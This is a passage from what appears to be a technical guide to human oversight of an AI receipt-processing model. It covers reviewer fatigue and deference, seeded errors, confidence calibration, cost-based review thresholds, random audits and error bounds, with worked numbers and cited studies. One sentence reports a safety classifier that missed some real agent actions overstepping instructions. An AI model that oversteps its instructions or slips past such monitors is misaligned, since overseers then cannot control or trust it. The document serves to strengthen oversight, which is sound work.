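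Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend checking. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average and the reviewer searches steadily, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair one, and c the minutes lost if it escapes. Checking is worthwhile only when q exceeds κ/(c − R), and the best checking time is then

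V = κ × ln[q(c − R)/κ].

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, a reviewer facing a 10% error rate should check for 12.3 minutes and will miss errors in about 0.85% of drafts. A reviewer who believes that rate is only 1% will check for 0.8 minutes and miss errors in about 8.5% of drafts. Routine approval can therefore come from a wrong belief about the model's error rate as well as from laziness or fatigue. Telling reviewers the measured error rate is an easy remedy to try, although Lijo's experiment doesn't show how people would respond.

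People can also open the evidence and misjudge it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 people overseeing a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants asked whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed. In the second study, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

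For the third study, the researchers built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this screen, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new screen and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two decisions out of 48. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each screen. Their average confidence in those mistakes was higher with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The samples are small, but the results are a reason not to treat faster reviews or greater confidence as signs of better checking.

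### Indicators of routine approval

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes reading approval logs for signs that people are exercising judgment. It suggests tracking edits, rejections and time to approval, and periodically planting incorrect but harmless actions. If the logs show that people consistently approve actions by reflex, the scheme classifies the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require a person's approval. The receipt service could use the following indicators.

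| Indicator | Warning sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and rejection rates | Reviewers change far fewer decisions than an audit finds wrong | The audited receipts were harder than the usual queue |
| Evidence opened | Reviewers approve without enlarging the photograph or opening the policy | The first screen already showed everything they needed |
| Very short reviews | Approval comes faster than anyone could read the receipt | The reviewer has just seen an identical receipt |
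| Catch rate by position in the session | Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors late in the session | Later seeds were harder, or different people worked longer |

Handle time and approvals without comment are easy to collect, but they aren't enough without the other measures. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

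These records can also matter legally. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, European data-protection authorities say that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has advised that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Neither authority sets a maximum approval rate. A record of what reviewers opened, changed and caught is therefore better evidence than a policy saying that a person approves every decision.

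### Seeded errors and rare targets

Unlike an ordinary gold item, a seeded error shows the reviewer a model answer that is deliberately wrong. The receipt service might show a total of 84.50 beside a receipt for 48.50. The service must prevent approved seeds from triggering payments. It should also include known correct decisions, since someone who rejects everything would catch every seed. If the service plants 15 errors a day, it will have 150 after ten working days. A 70% catch rate would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or about 13 points if calculated separately for each third of the session.

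Seeded errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company, an error that left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44–67% of other kinds of error. In Anthropic's early tests, its classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. That gap is consistent with seeded errors being easier to spot, though the two sets also involved different kinds of danger.

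Ghanem proposes measuring the difference with a ratio:

ρ = miss rate on the model's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors.

If reviewers miss 40% of the model's real errors but only 20% of the seeded ones, ρ, the ratio of the two miss rates, is 2, and the seeded test shows half the real miss rate. To calculate ρ, experts have to find the real errors in decisions that reviewers have already approved. Using past model errors as seeds should make the test more realistic, as long as reviewers don't recognise them.

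Rare errors are also easier to miss, as the breast-screening study suggested. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this effect in 2005. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves, so a team should measure the catch rate again after each major improvement. Seeding errors frequently can hide this decline by making errors less rare.

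In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Slowing people down may not fix this. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including forced delays and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

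### Blind decisions, rotation and fewer reviews

Blind review of a random sample, in which reviewers don't see the model's answer, can show how much that answer sways reviewers who do see it. If blind reviewers disagree with the model on 12% of receipts while the others change only 3% of similar ones, showing the answer accounts for the 9-point gap. Experts still need to check the disagreements, because seeing the model's answer may have kept some reviewers from making mistakes.

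Shorter sessions and task rotation are reasonable responses to a catch rate that falls over time, but Anthropic's result doesn't show that a break would restore attention. The receipt service can test this by randomly assigning reviewers to different session lengths, placing seeded errors at random positions, and comparing both catch rates and speed.

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for sending people fewer routine requests, because each one uses attention they may need later for a dangerous request. This is plausible, but the people who wrote rules in Yan's study saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 and still approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they were shown. A smaller queue gives reviewers more time for each decision, but the team still has to measure whether they use that time to check.

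## Does the model's confidence match how often people correct it?

The receipt service uses the model's confidence to choose which receipts people review, so a misleading score wastes reviewers' time and lets errors through. The team checks the score with a plot called a reliability diagram. They group reviewed receipts by confidence and compare the share that reviewers corrected in each group with the error rate the score implies, which is one minus the group's average confidence. This table shows invented correction rates for four kinds of score.

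| Average confidence | Implied error rate | Calibrated | Overconfident | Underconfident | Flat |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 40% | 40% | 55% | 22% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 38% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.88 | 12% | 12% | 22% | 5% | 15% |

If the score is overconfident, reviewers correct more decisions than it implies, and the service automates too many. If it is underconfident, reviewers spend time on decisions that were mostly right. A flat line means reviewers correct decisions at the same rate whatever the score, so the score doesn't help identify which receipts need review. Small language models can come close to this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

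Larger models differ widely in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models answered 34 questions about charts, each in three versions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average of 97.8% but was right only 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89.3%.

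Calibration error reduces the plot to one number:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of items) × |average confidence − share correct|.

If the three groups in the table are equally large, the overconfident, underconfident and flat scores all have a calibration error of 0.13, so it doesn't show which fault a score has. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the gap with its sign, which separates overconfidence from underconfidence, and notes that calibration error depends on how many groups the analyst chooses. Small groups also inflate the error by chance, typically to about 0.03 for a perfectly calibrated score on 300 receipts in five groups.

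A team also needs to know how well the score ranks decisions. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a score that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Recalibration, which maps each score to the accuracy observed at that score, corrects overconfidence. It can't make a score separate correct decisions from wrong ones if it doesn't already, so a team with such a score needs a different one. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, recalibrated a score for data read from invoices, and calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034 while AUROC barely changed (0.928 before and 0.926 after).

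### A good average that hides two bad ones

The model's average confidence is 0.88 for both the English and the Spanish receipts in the daily queue, so reviewers should correct about 12% of each. They correct 12% overall (180 of 1,500), but 20% of the Spanish receipts (60 of 300) and 10% of the English ones (120 of 1,200). The model is therefore overconfident by 8 points in Spanish and underconfident by 2 points in English. The two gaps cancel in the overall rate because there are four times as many English receipts. Grouped by language, the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.032.

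The 10-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points. Splitting the queue into finer confidence groups might not reveal the problem, because the languages could offset each other within every group, so the team has to draw a separate plot for each language.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, warn against comparing calibration errors when accuracy differs. If two models state 100% confidence in every answer but are right 90% and 80% of the time, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.20, even though they express confidence identically. The receipt model likewise has the same average confidence in both languages but is wrong more often in Spanish. This is a good objection to ranking models by calibration error, but for routing the team needs a confidence score that falls when receipts are harder,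 and the receipt model's score does not.

### When corrections misstate errors

The plot counts every correction as a model error, so reviewers who defer to the model can make an overconfident score look calibrated, and reviewers who change correct decisions can make a calibrated score look overconfident. Solving the earlier correction-rate formula for the model's error rate gives the error rates that would fit the example's corrections.

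| | English | Spanish | Whole queue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correction rate | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Error rate if reviewers catch 60% of errors and make no wrong changes | 17% | 33% | 20% |
| Error rate if reviewers catch every error but change 5% of correct decisions | 5% | 16% | 7% |

With deferential reviewers, the model is overconfident in both languages, including English, where it had seemed slightly underconfident.

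Deference to the model can also change the slope of the plot. If reviewers can see the confidence score, they may check high-confidence receipts less carefully. Corrections would then fall as confidence rises even if errors did not, making a useless score look informative. The team should base the plot on expert labels from blind review of a sample, and use everyday corrections only as an early warning.

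The confidence score must also refer to the same thing reviewers judge. Lonkar points out that high confidence in individual words doesn't show that an amount belongs in the debit column. If a receipt has five fields, each 98% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the whole receipt is right only about 90% of the time.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a blind audit confirms error rates of 10% in English and 20% in Spanish. With the costs used earlier ($40 for an error, $2 for a review, and 5% of decisions still wrong after review), a reviewed receipt costs an average of 2 + 0.05 × 40 = $4. Accepting a Spanish receipt without review would cost an average of 0.20 × 40 = $8, so each review saves $4. Accepting an English one would cost $4, so review saves nothing on average. The queue's entire saving, $1,200 a day, comes from the 300 Spanish receipts. Some English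 reviews still save money, but those just below the 0.90 threshold cost more than they save.

The 0.90 threshold derived earlier from these costs applies to the true probability of a correct decision. If the gaps of 8 and 2 points hold at every score, the service should review Spanish receipts that score below 0.98 and English ones below 0.88. Recalibrating each language separately and keeping the 0.90 threshold would send the same receipts to review, and is easier to maintain because the scores remain usable when costs change. Recalibrating the pooled queue on its average confidence would change nothing, because that average is already right.

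Recalibrating each language separately requires enough data in each one. If a day's 300 Spanish receipts are split into five confidence groups, each group's error rate has a margin of about 10 points. Ten days' receipts reduce that to about 3. Kumar applied a score trained on invoices to 828 fields from receipts, and recalibration cut its calibration error from 0.237 to 0.025. He suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for a new kind of document. But he used five-fold cross-validation, which normally fits each version on four fifths of the data, or about 660 fields here, so his result doesn't show that 165 are enough.

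The Spanish threshold of 0.98 is also an extrapolation, because reviewers have seen no receipts that score 0.90 or more. The service needs a random audit in that range before relying on the threshold.

Limited capacity makes the choice harder. Lonkar's framework minimises the combined cost of errors and reviews while limiting both the share of documents sent to people and the rate of critical errors. If the queue is too long, the team can rank receipts by the expected saving from review:

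saving = (1 − q − r)L − c,

where, as before, q is the probability that the decision is right, r the error rate after review, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Reviewing a claim with a probability of 0.92 and a possible loss of $400 saves $10, whereas reviewing one with a probability of 0.88 and a possible loss of $40 saves $0.80. A queue sorted by confidence alone would put the less valuable review first. Lonkar would choose the threshold on one set of documents and test it once on another. If no threshold meets the limits, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no results from using it.

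### Where the confidence score comes from

A team can estimate a language model's confidence from token probabilities, the probability the model assigns to each piece of text it writes. It can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or run the model several times and count how often the answers agree. Kumar compared all three methods on 267 invoice fields read by GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

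| Source of confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Combined score | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Combined score after recalibration | 0.926 | 0.034 |

With so few fields, the differences in AUROC between the three basic methods could be chance, but the combined score's advantage is large. The combined score also uses evidence from the document, such as how clearly text-recognition software could read the value, and checks whether two differently worded requests to the model produced the same answer. Kumar's explanation is that a model can confidently transcribe a smudge, and its own probabilities then don't show that the page was illegible.

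Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, found similar results at the Singaporean bank OCBC with two newer models. Stated confidence and agreement across five samples had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74. Repeated sampling was no better than asking once, because the models often returned the same wrong value every time. A combined score that also used the value's position on the page and whether a second model agreed reached at least 0.90. If at most 10% of automatically approved fields could be wrong, the basic scores could be used to approve at most 7% of fields, and the combined score 49–72%.

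But one wrong field in ten is a lot for a payment system. At a 5% limit, the full method approved only 28% of fields on the real invoices. The comparison may also understate how well stated confidence works. One of the two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the worst Brier score of the 15 that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on 200 multiple-choice questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103.

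Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, and these probabilities depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text that came before them. The average AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 after a bare question to 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so the change of prompt could decide which method looked better, and it clearly did in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. A team that edits its prompt should redraw the reliability plot, even if the answers look the same.

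AI agents may also need a confidence score before they start work, so that a person can take over tasks the agents are likely to fail. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their own success on command-line tasks from the description alone, and all were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. On the harder set of tasks they lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. Fine-tuning for calibration can help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it cut the calibration error of a score based on repeated samples from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar kinds of question, and from 0.305 to 0.182, which is still large, on unfamiliar ones.

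### How much review a reliability target requires

A model that is wrong on 20% of cases is much more useful if reviewers can find most of the errors by checking a quarter of the cases than if they have to check nearly all of them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this difference at the data company Scale AI. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole process is

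reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review.

They chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming for 81% reliability, and then tested whether the other half supported a claim of at least 76%. The five-point margin allowed for thresholds that looked more reliable on the first half than they were.

| System | Accuracy without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability |
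|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 requires a third more review to meet the same target because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. By the formula, reviewers who chose cases at random would have to check nearly half of them for either system to reach 81%. Using stated confidence to choose cases therefore saves a useful amount of work, even with an AUROC of only 0.6 to 0.7.

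The share of cases that people review also depends on how finely a system grades its confidence. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranks its answers better than MiniMax M3 but needs far more review, because its nearest threshold overshoots the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

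The main weakness is that no clinicians reviewed the cases. The calculation instead assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, whichever cases they receive. GPT-5.4 would still meet the target if that figure were 80.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5 if it were 67.7%. But low-confidence cases are probably harder for people too, and clinicians who see the system's answer may defer to it. A hospital would need to measure reviewers' accuracy on the cases it sends them.

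### Thresholds with a guarantee

Setting a threshold of 0.90 doesn't ensure that 90% of accepted decisions are right. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that provides a statistical guarantee, using language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. It starts with a few hundred items labelled by people:

1. Set a very high threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people on the items it accepts.
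2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate.
3. Lower the threshold in small steps, repeating the calculation.
4. Keep the last threshold before the bound exceeds the permitted rate.

The bound matters because an observed error rate can fall below the limit by chance. Suppose the receipt service allows an error rate of up to 10% and finds 25 errors among 300 accepted receipts. The observed rate is 8.3%, but the 90% upper bound is 10.8%, so the threshold fails. With 20 errors, the bound would be about 9% and the threshold would pass.

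Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, with 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target in 90.8% of them, as designed, and accepted 55.7% of items. Setting GPT-4's threshold at 0.90 accepted 89.6% of items but met the target in only 42.0% of splits. Choosing the threshold from the observed rate, without the upper bound, met the target in 47.5% of splits.

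The method works with almost any confidence score, but a poor score leaves more items for people. To improve the score, Jung and colleagues prompted the model several times with examples of different annotators' choices and averaged the results. This cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 on one dataset. They also ran cheaper models first and sent GPT-4 only the items on which those models had low confidence. In a test on chatbot conversations, human annotators agreed with one another less on the items the models left unjudged (82%) than on those they judged (90%). One reviewer's answer may therefore not be enough to settle the cases that reach people.

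The guarantee is about agreement with people, so the model can meet it while repeating mistakes they share. It also applies to accepted items on average, so error rates of 7% in English and 22% in Spanish would satisfy a 10% limit if four fifths of accepted receipts were English. The service would need a separate test for each language. The labelled items must also resemble the ones the model will judge. The method still met its targets when Jung and colleagues calibrated it on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, but a new type of receipt could be a larger change. The receipt service can't take its labelled sample from the review queue, because the queue contains none of the receipts that the model currently decides alone.

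## How are errors found among items nobody reviewed?

If the receipt service's model confidently approves a forged restaurant bill, nobody checks it and the log contains no correction. This is called selective verification, because whether an item gets a label depends on the model's output. The 12% correction rate in the queue is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate among the 8,500 decisions a day that the model makes alone.

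The same gap appears wherever a decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved. The lender could test a stricter model on those loans, but it couldn't learn whether the people it had turned away would have repaid. The receipt service, by contrast, keeps the photographs, so an expert can still check a decision that nobody reviewed.

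### Why the queue can't supply the answer

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) apply the correction to an invented screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have biopsies, which find disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have biopsies, which find disease in 5.

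Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But if patients without biopsies have the disease at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have it, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan would then have caught 67 of 117 cases, a recall of 57%.

The corrected recall depends heavily on the 40 biopsies done after normal scans. It would be 77% if those biopsies had found 2 cases instead of 5, and 100% if they had found none. The receipt service's queue has no group comparable to these 40 patients, who were checked despite a normal result.

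*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that a better formula can't make up for the missing labels. Two services could have identical queues and identical corrections even if every automatic decision is right in one and wrong in the other. Any calculation based on the queue gives the same answer for both, so an upper limit on missed errors that holds in both cases has to allow for all 8,500 automatic decisions being wrong.

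A team can avoid this result only by adding assumptions, for instance that the error rate keeps falling smoothly as confidence rises above 0.90. Data from the review queue can't be used to test that assumption. Reweighting the reviewed receipts to resemble the unreviewed ones doesn't work either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections assume every item had a real chance of being labeled, but the receipts decided automatically had no chance.

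### Random audits

In a random audit, people review a random sample that includes decisions the model made alone. Suppose experts who can't see the model's answers check 300 of the day's 8,500 automatic decisions and find 6 errors. That 2% error rate implies about 170 errors a day, in addition to the 180 that reviewers catch in the queue. Automatic decisions are much less likely to be wrong than queued ones, but there are so many that they account for almost half of the errors.

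The exact 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.74% to 4.30%, or from 63 to 366 errors a day. If the true rate were 0.74%, only 2.5% of samples would contain 6 or more errors, and if it were 4.30%, only 2.5% would contain 6 or fewer. The approximate formula used earlier for percent agreement would give 0.4% to 3.6%, which is too low at both ends because the sample contains so few errors.

The upper limit here is almost six times the lower one, even though the interval is only a few percentage points wide. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn against mistaking a narrow interval for a precise estimate. A survey of 2,400 people has a margin of error of at most 2 percentage points, but if 2% of them believe that the Earth is flat, that margin is as large as the group.

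If the audit finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. When the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If 300 checks find no errors, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 85 errors a day.

Ruling out smaller numbers of errors soon requires many checks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 17 of the 8,500 decisions (0.2%) are wrong, experts would have to check about 1,370 and find no errors, which is nearly as much work as the daily queue. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of checks must grow in proportion to the number of unreviewed items divided by the number of errors to rule out. This holds even if the audit chooses each item based on the previous answers.

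*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, used an imprecise error estimate to check which of its findings could change. A model had excluded most of the records that the search returned. An audit of 207 exclusions found one mistake, a rate of 0.48% with an interval from 0.01% to 2.66%. At that rate, about nine of the 1,860 records nobody had checked were wrongly excluded, and including them would have added roughly four studies to the final review. Four more studies could not have changed the ranking of the main categories, but they could have reversed one finding that rested on 42 of 83 studies. The receipt service could likewise check whether 366 errors a day would change any decision it has to make.

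Repeating an audit until it passes invalidates its guarantee. If 1% of automatic decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no errors, but a team that draws 20 such samples has a 63% chance of getting at least one with no errors. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a similar bias in legal document review, where teams often stop the first time a sample suggests that they have found enough relevant documents. In a simple example, a team that aims to find 50% of the relevant documents, and checks its progress against a sample of 10 of them, would on average have found about 45% when it stopped. For a related reason, a team that uses the audited errors to choose a new threshold needs a fresh sample to test it.

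### Stratified samples and weights

A simple random sample of 300 automatic decisions would contain about 240 English receipts and 60 Spanish ones. Even if all 60 were right, the Spanish error rate could be as high as 5%. The service can learn more about the smaller group by drawing 150 receipts from each language, which is called stratified sampling.

Suppose this audit finds 2 English errors and 7 Spanish ones. Dividing 9 by 300 gives an error rate of 3%, which is too high because Spanish receipts make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the automatic decisions. Inverse-probability weights correct this by counting each audited receipt as one divided by its chance of selection. Experts checked 150 of 6,800 English receipts, so each stands for 45.3. They checked 150 of 1,700 Spanish ones, so each stands for 11.3. The estimated number of errors is

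2 × 45.3 + 7 × 11.3 = 170,

which is 2% of 8,500. The extra Spanish checks reduce the standard error of the Spanish rate from 2.7 to 1.7 points, while the standard error of the overall rate barely changes (0.82 points instead of 0.80).

Stratifying by the kind of item helps even more when one kind is very rare. Jarmak gives an example where 95% of items are routine, 3% are borderline and 2% are defects. A sample of 100 in those proportions contains two defects, so missing one moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, one miss moves it by 2.5 points, but the results then need weighting to represent ordinary traffic.

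The service has to record each item's chance of selection when it draws the sample, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. It can audit receipts near the threshold more often than those that score 0.99, but every receipt needs some chance of selection. Large weights make an estimate sensitive to single errors. One more English error in this audit would add 45 errors a day to the total.

### The elusion test

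Lawyers developed a version of the random audit, called an elusion test, for lawsuits in which one side must find and hand over relevant documents. Software ranks millions of documents, people review the highest-ranked ones, and the rest go unread. The test uses a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of all unread documents that are relevant.

A low elusion rate, the share of documents judged non-relevant that are actually relevant, is easy to misread. Grossman and Cormack imagine a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant and a review that finds none of them. Its elusion is also 1%, which looks excellent. Recall is the useful measure, and calculating it requires estimating how many relevant documents the review found as well as how many it missed.

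Estimated recall can still be far too high if the calculation assumes that reviewers' labels are correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. An elusion test finds that 2% of the unread documents are relevant, and experts then check samples of the documents that people had reviewed as well.

| Group | Documents | Relevant, trusting reviewers | Relevant, using expert checks |
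|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not relevant | 750,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Estimated recall | | 76% | 37% |

Reviewers had already seen most of the missing documents, and an elusion test doesn't cover documents that were reviewed. The example assumes that reviewers wrongly dismissed 40% of the documents they marked as not relevant, which is extreme, and the example's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But he also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test gave a recall of 100%, while a blinded expert check of the whole collection gave 64%. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) reports the same 64% and describes it as the highest recall possible given how often the first reviewers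 disagreed with the expert. Relativity, which sells widely used review software, says in its *Review validation statistics* that its validation does not check for human error.

Grossman and Cormack recommend a single sample of 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they marked not relevant and 1,600 that nobody read. An expert reviews them in mixed order without knowing which group each came from. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, a two-sided interval puts the share of relevant documents among all those unread at no more than 0.23%, a slightly more cautious limit than the rule of three gives. The receipt service could sample corrected, confirmed and automatic decisions in the same way, and measure its reviewers' mistakes and the model's unseen errors against one standard.

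### Combining human and model labels

Expert labels are expensive, while a second AI model could check all 8,500 automatic decisions cheaply but make mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate in a form that amounts to

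error rate = λ × (checker's average on unaudited items) + average of (expert label − λ × checker label) on audited items.

Each label is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much weight the AI checker gets. At λ = 1, the team starts from the checker's estimate of the error rate and adjusts it by the checker's average mistake on the audited items. At λ = 0, the team ignores the checker. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the checker is biased, as long as the audited items are a random sample.

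Suppose the checker flags 5.5% of the 8,200 unaudited receipts and 18 of the 300 audited ones (6%), including 5 of the 6 errors that the experts found. At λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 5.5% + (6 − 18)/300, or 1.5%. This is below the experts' 2% because the checker flagged a slightly larger share of the audited receipts than of the unaudited ones, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a larger share of doubtful receipts.

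Here, however, the checker's 13 false alarms add more noise than its information removes. The standard error is 1.25 points, compared with 0.81 for the experts' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness in the original method by choosing λ from the data. The best value here is about 0.26, which gives an estimate of 1.9% and improves precision as much as about 80 extra expert labels would. If the checker had raised only 2 false alarms in the sample, the improvement would have matched almost 400 extra labels. These figures are rough because they rely on large-sample formulas and there are only 6 errors.

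A team can also choose which items the experts label. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) direct human labels towards the items the models are most uncertain about, then reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased. This saves labels if the models' uncertainty is a good guide to their errors. If the checker is confidently wrong about a type of receipt, experts will seldom see those receipts, and each one they do see will carry a very large weight in the estimate. A minimum sampling rate for every item limits both problems.

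### What reversed appeals can prove

Besides audits, complaints from the people affected can provide information about unreviewed decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a paper from Meta, works out what a platform can conclude from appeals against automatic removals of posts. The paper is theoretical and reports no results from real data.

Because appeals are a biased sample, their success rate is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Agarwal and colleagues use appeals to set a lower limit instead. Let D be the number of removals, F the unknown number that were wrong under the platform's own policy, and R the number that the platform reversed on appeal. If each reversal is an admission that a different removal was wrong, then

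R ≤ F.

This lower limit holds regardless of who appeals. If few people do, R is small and the limit is weak but still valid. It also holds before all the appeals have arrived, because later reversals can only raise R. The team can therefore check the count every day without the problem that affects repeated audits.

Some reversals may not be real admissions of error, for example because a user supplied new evidence or the platform restored a post as a goodwill gesture. If ε is the share of such reversals, at least (1 − ε)R removals were wrong. The platform has missed its target if

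(1 − ε)R/D > b,

where b is the error budget, the share of removals that it had declared in advance could be wrong.

In the paper's example, a platform makes one million removals with a budget of 3%, or 30,000, for wrongful ones. It reverses 47,000 removals (4.7%) on appeal. The platform has therefore missed its target unless more than 17,000 of those reversals (36.2%) were spurious. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether that many could be. If every reversal was genuine, the breach would be visible after about 64% of the successful appeals had arrived.

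User reports give a similar limit on recall. Let C be the number of posts that the platform left up and then removed after a confirmed report, δ the share of these that were not genuine misses, and T the number of correct removals. Then

recall ≤ T/(T + (1 − δ)C).

If every reversal and all 140,000 confirmed reports are genuine, T is at most 953,000, so recall is at most 953,000/1,093,000, or 87.2%. Recall therefore cannot meet a 95% target, no matter how few users report posts.

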